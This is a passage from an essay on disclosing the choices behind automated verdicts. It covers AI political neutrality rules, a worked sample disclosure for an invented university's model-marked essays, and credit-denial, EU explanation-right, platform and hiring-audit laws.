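The government has a good claim to specify what it buys. A citizen who asks a tax office's chatbot about a deduction should not get a lecture on redistribution. The surveys suggest that many Democrats as well as Republicans perceive the lean the order complains about. The memo can also make available system prompts and test results that a single customer could rarely obtain. And if no public body sets a standard, company executives will, as Hall, who co-wrote the slant study, points out in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*. He also faults the administration for not saying how to define or measure bias, or how to avoid sliding into censorship.

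One argument against having a government judge neutrality is that it is a party to the disputes. The order's leading example of ideology comes from its opponents, and a later president could rewrite the list to suit the other side. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls the implications for Black communities "deeply concerning". To be safe, a company might train its model to avoid the subject of systemic racism, and a student who asked why American cities are segregated would then get a worse answer.

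American broadcasters faced something similar from 1949 to 1987, when the Fairness Doctrine required them to cover controversial issues and include contrasting views. The regulator dropped it partly because it had concluded that stations were avoiding controversy to stay out of trouble.

How much the federal rules affect other users depends on whether companies build a separate version for the government. The memo allows for this, since agencies can add their own instructions to a model. But separate versions cost money, and a company may find it easier to change the model that all its customers use. Foreign rules pose the same risk, and the memo lets agencies ask vendors about any change they made to comply with a foreign government's regulations. Foreign governments that buy the same model have as much reason to ask what the company changed for the U.S. government.

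## What an honest disclosure would contain

A government that asks what a company changed in its chatbot for another customer is asking about a choice that people made. Anyone a machine has marked, scored or banned could ask the same kind of question. To answer it honestly, an institution would usually have to weaken its claim to neutrality. A university or a lender can rarely show that a verdict is neutral, but it can often show that the verdict follows from choices it is willing to name. It could then claim that, given this question, tracking list, set of sources, rubric, model and cut-off, the verdict is X.

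If the media watchdog with the flawless checker had stated how many stories it monitored from each outlet, few readers would have concluded that one outlet was four times worse than the other.

People who disagree about values can still accept the same conditional claim. Two people who disagree about whether hate speech rules should protect socialists can agree that a post about socialists breaks no rule under a platform's current definition. They can then argue about the definition itself.

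Some verdicts don't depend on the choice of marking scheme. An essay copied word for word from a website, for example, fails under any scheme a university would consider. An institution can fairly say this in its disclosure, but only if it has tried the other schemes.

### From the claim to its contents

Suppose a student gets 58 for an essay and learns that the mark depends on six choices. She can use this information only if the choices are disclosed in a form she could apply herself, including the weights, the prompt and the model's version. If the judge settled a trade-off by silently supplying a value of its own, the stated choices don't produce her mark, and the claim that the mark follows from them is false.

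She also needs to know who made each choice and what alternatives they considered. For example, if she learns that two examiners voted against the 40% weight for argument, she can see that the weight was a choice and not a fact about essays.

The conditional claim also assumes that the machine applies the rubric as written. Machines don't always do this, and they may make more errors for some groups of students, so she needs error rates by group. She also needs to know how often verdicts change under other reasonable choices, which shows how much the conditions matter. She needs a log of changes, because if the department edited the prompt in October, her mark may not be comparable with one from September.

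Finally, she needs a way to object, whether she thinks the machine misapplied the rubric to her essay or thinks the rubric itself is wrong. Most appeal systems handle only the first kind of complaint. A student who thinks evidence should count for more than argument has to take that to the people who set the weights, so the disclosure should explain how to reach them.

### A sample disclosure

Northmere is an invented university whose history department uses a language model to mark a first-year essay. The model scores each essay from 0 to 100 on four criteria, and ordinary software combines the scores into a mark. The department could publish the following disclosure.

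> **First-year history essay, autumn term.** These marks follow from the six choices in the first table. The department does not claim they are the only fair marks.

| Choice | What the department uses | Who decided | Main alternative and why it lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How good two lecturers would judge this essay to be | Head of teaching | Progress since the last essay; first-years have no earlier essay |
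| Tracking list | All 1,200 essays handed in on time; lecturers mark late ones | Module leader | Including late essays; some arrive after the model has finished |
| Sources | The essay and 14 set readings, without the student's name | Module leader | Web search; it would check more facts but use different sources for each essay |
| Rubric | Argument 40%, evidence 30%, structure 15%, writing 15% | Exam board, by four votes to two | Argument 30%, evidence 40%; the majority thought it would reward summaries |
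| Model | Model A, 1 September version, with the prompt in an appendix | Module leader | Model B; it agreed with lecturers less often in a trial on 150 essays |
| Cut-off | 40 to pass, then 50, 60 and 70 for the higher classes | University senate | A pass mark of 35 for first-years; the senate wanted one scale for every year |

> **How often the class changes.** The department marked all 1,200 essays again with one choice changed at a time.

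| What changed | Essays that changed class | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Model A marked them again) | 36 | 3% |
| Argument 30%, evidence 40% | 84 | 7% |
| All four criteria 25% | 132 | 11% |
| "Critical analysis" means comparing two accounts instead of finding flaws in one | 108 | 9% |
| Model B | 312 | 26% |
| At least one of the above | 444 | 37% |

> A lecturer read each of the 444 essays and set its final class. To check for errors, two lecturers marked a random 300 essays without seeing the model's marks, then agreed on a class for each. Before they conferred, they had given the same class to 186 of the 300 (62%).

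| Model A's class, compared with the lecturers' | English is the student's first language (210 essays) | Another first language (90 essays) |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 32 (15%) | 22 (24%) |
| The same | 140 (67%) | 59 (66%) |
| Too high | 38 (18%) | 9 (10%) |

> The 9-point gap in the "too low" row has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so it may be due to chance. The department will double the sample next term. On 14 October, the module leader deleted "reward originality" from the prompt because Model A was treating unusual vocabulary as originality. The department re-marked the 212 essays it had already scored, and 19 changed class. Within 20 working days, any student can have a lecturer mark their essay afresh without seeing the model's mark. Anyone can propose a change to the rubric, and the exam board publishes its replies each June.

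A department that published only the model's overall accuracy, 67% for one group and 66% for the other, would make the model seem to treat both groups equally. It would also need to disclose that the model was more likely to mark essays too low when the writer's first language was not English, and more likely to mark them too high when the writer's first language was English.

### How much depends on the choices

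A student's essay might score 68 for argument, 50 for evidence, 60 for structure and 62 for writing. Under the department's weights, her mark is 27.2 + 15 + 9 + 9.3 = 60.5, which is a 2:1. If argument counts for 30% and evidence for 40%, it falls to 58.7, a 2:2. If the two criteria always share 70% of the weight, her mark is 53.3 + 18a, where a is the weight for argument, so she gets the 2:1 only if argument carries more than about 37%. The two examiners who lost the vote would have given her the lower class, so she can see that her result depended on a decision that reasonable historians disagreed about.

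Of the 300 essays in the random sample, 189 kept their class in every test, but the lecturers disagreed with the model about 38 of them (20%). Of the 111 that changed class at least once, the lecturers disagreed about 63 (57%). The tests are therefore a good way to choose essays for a lecturer to read, but they miss errors that both models and all the weightings share. If the 20% rate holds for all 756 stable essays, the model gave about 150 of them a class that two lecturers would reject.

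Testing one choice at a time can also miss the combined effect of several. An essay marked 61.5 stays above 60 if either new weights or a new model lowers its mark by one, but falls to 59.5 if both do.

The department picks the alternatives it tests, so it could make its marks look solid by testing only tiny changes, such as 39% for argument instead of 40%. This would be harder if the university required every department to test each option that lost a vote or that a student or lecturer formally proposed. The department could also let outsiders rerun the marking with their own choices.

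If a system rarely gives adverse verdicts, an honest report also has to state the number of changed verdicts as a share of the adverse ones. In the Bluesky tests, changing a few verdicts in a hundred was enough to halve the number of flagged posts.

All this takes time, although the reruns need little more than computing power. If a lecturer takes 20 minutes to read an essay, marking all 1,200 by hand would take 400 hours. Marking the random sample twice takes 200 hours, and reading the 333 unstable essays outside the sample takes another 111. The department saves only 89 hours, before any appeals. With 12,000 essays and the same sample size, it would spend about 1,640 hours instead of 4,000. A small department might reasonably conclude that honest machine marking isn't worth the trouble.

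### Credit denials in the United States

When an American lender denies someone credit, Regulation B already requires it to give that applicant the specific, principal reasons. These must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). A lender that used a consumer report must also name the company that supplied it, as PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes.

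The CFPB publishes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons for denying credit, such as insufficient income. In a 2023 circular, the agency said that a lender using AI may not rely on that checklist when none of the sample reasons accurately describes why the model rejected someone (CFPB, 2023). It withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, along with an earlier one on complex algorithms and dozens of other documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The regulation still binds lenders, but they lost the agency's explanation of how it applies to AI.

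The CFPB may have replaced its withdrawn 2022 circular. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, writes that the agency issued a new circular on 5 May 2026. But his description closely matches the 2022 circular, so he may have confused the two. He also runs a company that sells risk-management services to lenders. Lenders would be safest following the wording of the regulation itself.

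Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, says bank regulators have not filled the gap. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, recently published a framework for supervising AI. Better Markets objects that the framework does not address the risk of a model rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models.

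Colorado will go further than the federal notice on one point. According to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026), from 1 January 2027 banks there must disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to deny them a loan or an account, and let them correct mistakes.

Even a perfect federal notice would explain only how the applicant scored under the lender's formula. "Too few accounts with a payment history" is a useful reason for someone who can open an account, but the applicant would not learn from it that the lender rejects everyone above a 10% risk of default, or that another lender's cut-off is 25%.

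### European rights to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people extra rights over decisions that software makes without human involvement. Credit agencies could once easily deflect claims under these rights by replying that they only calculated a score and the bank made the decision. The bank could then reply that it didn't know how the agency calculated the score.

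On 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract with the person. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains the ruling. The agency is therefore accountable for how it calculates the score.

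In a case about an Austrian woman, the court dealt with what the agency must explain. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She learned little about the assessment, according to the judgment on BAILII, a free database of court rulings. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, though the phone company had refused her as a poor risk.

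An expert appointed by the Austrian court listed the minimum that the woman should receive: the data about her, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. To let her check the answer, the expert added a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers. The court thought that anyone would need all of this to verify what the company had told her.

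Under the European court's February 2025 ruling, summarised in CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. It might be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

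That last suggestion is a kind of sensitivity report, but it changes details about the person and keeps the system fixed. She might learn that she would have passed with a different address, but not that she would have passed under another agency's formula or that the phone company could have accepted lower scores. A clear explanation can also be false, and the "equal weighting" reply gave her no way to tell whether it was. The expert's list would have exposed a contradiction that a plain-language summary could hide.

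The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to all online platforms since February 2024, requires a platform that removes a post or suspends an account to tell the user which rule it applied, on what facts, whether software detected the post or made the decision, and how to object. The user can complain for free, and the platform may not leave the complaint entirely to software. Platforms must also report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated systems, and the largest must break these figures down by official EU language. This is close to reporting error rates by group, which few laws require. But the platform only has to cite its public rule, so the user still won't see the prompt, the internal guidance or the score at which the post was removed.

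Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on "high-risk" systems, a category that includes credit scoring and the marking of students' work. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. Unlike the GDPR's right, this one applies even when software didn't decide alone, so a university can't avoid it by having a lecturer approve each mark. It applies only where no other EU law already gives the right.

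It is unclear when the right in Article 86 takes effect. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as credit scoring and exam marking, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The postponed parts reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113* do not include Article 86, so the right has formally applied since August 2026. But they do include the rules that define a high-risk system, so a lender could argue that the right covers no systems until December 2027.

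Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use on the starting date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Read literally, this would let a bank avoid Article 86 altogether if it installed a scoring system in November 2027 and never redesigned it.

BEUC, the federation of European consumer groups, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation should contain enough information for someone to recognise a breach of the law and complain about it. BEUC wants organisations to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons if they refuse. These are proposals for the European Commission's guidelines and are not in the Act's text.

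### Which choices the laws reach

The British government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard comes closest to full disclosure. Departments fill in a public record for any algorithm they use that significantly influences decisions about the public. The template has fields for the official responsible, the purpose, the alternatives the department considered, the data, the model and its performance, the role of human reviewers, and how people can appeal. The government made these records compulsory for central departments in February 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025.

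| | Question | Tracking list | Sources | Rubric | Model | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit-denial notice | No | No | Supplier of the credit report | Main reasons, without weights | No | No |
| GDPR, after the two rulings | In outline | No | Personal data used | How the data counted | No | Only through what would have changed the result |
| Digital Services Act | No | Whether a complaint led to the post | No | Public rule, without the prompt | Whether software decided | No |
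| AI Act, Article 86 | No | No | No | Main elements of the decision | Its role | No |
| UK records | Yes | In outline | Main datasets | In outline | Yes | No |

A court could give "main elements" a broader reading than the one in the table. Still, none of these laws clearly requires an institution to publish its cut-off, and none requires it to report how often its verdicts would change under other choices. The documents that vendors give US agencies under the 2025 procurement memo contain some of the same information, but the people the system judges don't receive them.

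### An open list and its critics

Wikipedia's volunteer editors do much of what a disclosure should do when they rate sources. Their public list rates several hundred outlets that editors have repeatedly argued about, from "generally reliable" to "deprecated", which means that articles should almost never cite the outlet. Each entry gives a short reason and links to the discussions behind the rating. The page's history records every change, and any editor can reopen a rating. Ratings can also be specific, so that Fox News's coverage of politics and science is rated separately from its other news.

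DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, explains that people fight over the list because AI companies train their models on Wikipedia, so whoever controls which sources it treats as reliable influences what the models, and then people, learn. Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder turned critic, has argued that it should treat The Epoch Times as reliable. He told Reason's *Can You Trust Wikipedia?* (2026) that Wikipedia "has come to be dominated by the Left". Jimmy Wales, the other founder, told the magazine that the idea of a takeover by "woke activists" doesn't make sense. Complaints don't come only from the right. In 2024 editors rated the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group, as unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and dozens of Jewish organisations protested.

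Defenders reply that the standard is the same for everyone. According to Tech Policy Press' *Grokipedia Won't Destroy Knowledge, But It Might Divide Us More*, Wikipedia accepts right-leaning outlets with strong fact-checking and holds left-wing outlets to the same test. Wales told the Lawfare podcast that editors consider, among other things, what an outlet does after it makes a mistake. That is a sensible criterion, but deciding whether a correction was prompt and honest still takes judgment, and the editors who vote are not a random sample of readers. Publishing the list doesn't answer Sanger's complaint about who the editors are.

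A published source list lets a critic object to a named outlet with the reasons in front of him. Facebook dropped its list of feeds within weeks of disclosing it, whereas Wikipedia's editors have kept theirs through years of argument. Elon Musk responded by starting a rival encyclopedia, Grokipedia, whose articles are written by an AI and can't be edited by users. It cites the conspiracy site Infowars in some places, as DiResta said on Lawfare's podcast. A reader who dislikes Wikipedia's list can check what it excludes and decide whether Grokipedia's sources are better.

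### Gaming and trade secrets

People who know the rules can exploit them, as the students who fed nonsense to essay-scoring programs did, but disclosure mostly harms criteria that were already poor proxies. FICO tells the public that payment history makes up about 35% of its score and the amounts a person owes about 30%. A borrower who responds by paying her bills on time improves her score and becomes a better risk. But some companies sold places as an "authorised user" on a stranger's credit card, which let people raise their scores with a payment history that wasn't theirs.

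Much of a disclosure wouldn't help anyone cheat the system. A spammer gains little from knowing who set a cut-off, which alternatives were rejected, or how often the system errs for each language. An institution can also delay disclosure, as exam boards do when they keep questions secret until the exam and publish them afterwards. A media watchdog could publish its list of stories at the end of each month. Secrecy also doesn't keep the rules from everyone equally, since people with money can pay a coach or consultant who has worked them out.

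Publishing a few items, such as the exact signals that trigger a fraud check, would do real damage. An institution could give those items to a regulator and state publicly that it has withheld them.

The same solution works for trade secrets. Dun & Bradstreet claimed that its calculation logic and exact data sources were trade secrets, according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ Judgement on Credit Scoring*, and Austrian law generally denied people access when it would endanger a business secret. The European court rejected such a general rule. The company must give the disputed information to a court or the data protection authority, which then weighs the secret against the person's rights. A lender may have spent years tuning its formula, and a competitor shouldn't be able to get it by applying for credit and being rejected. But a company would struggle to justify hiding how its cut-off affects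 different groups, or who approved it.

### Readers, auditors and enforcement

Few students would read all of Northmere's disclosure, just as most borrowers never study the terms of their loans. Worse, a page of precise percentages might lead people to think the marks are scientific, which would make the disclosure itself a claim of neutrality.

Part of the answer is to write for two audiences. The student needs a few lines saying that her mark was 60.5, that it would have been 58.7 under the weights the board rejected, and that she has 20 working days to ask for a lecturer. The full document is for people who act for many others, such as a student union, a journalist or a regulator. In Lowell, one teacher's complaint led to the rescoring, and the children didn't have to understand the scoring engine. Listing the rejected alternatives also makes it easier to see that people chose the percentages.

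Weak compliance is a more serious problem. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results, and tell candidates about the tool. The results compare how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. The law doesn't require employers to disclose any of the six choices, and an employer whose results show a large disparity may keep using the tool.

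For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would and found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices to candidates (3%). These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if its output largely determines the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer whose audit went badly has a reason to conclude that its tool isn't covered. Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller's auditors reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

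A better law would leave less to the institution's discretion. It could cover every decision of a certain kind, such as rejecting a job applicant or marking an exam, whatever part software plays. Every institution that makes such decisions, including those that use no AI, would file a record in one public register, so a missing record would be a visible breach. If a university filed nothing, its students could have an automatic right to a human mark, which would cost the university more than filing.

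Someone also has to check that the disclosures are true. An outsider who can only send questions to a system can find suspicious patterns, as Axios did with Truth Search AI, but cannot see a filter or a hidden prompt. An auditor needs the settings, the records of past verdicts, and the ability to rerun the system with one choice changed. The Digital Services Act provides some of this by requiring the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and allowing approved researchers to request internal data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to its public data.

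An auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could assign the auditors and bill the companies, much as some exam systems send outside examiners to schools. Even then, an auditor's access won't settle every argument. Upstart and its monitor still disagreed at the end, but both knew they were arguing about a specific margin of error, and outsiders could read the monitor's account of it.
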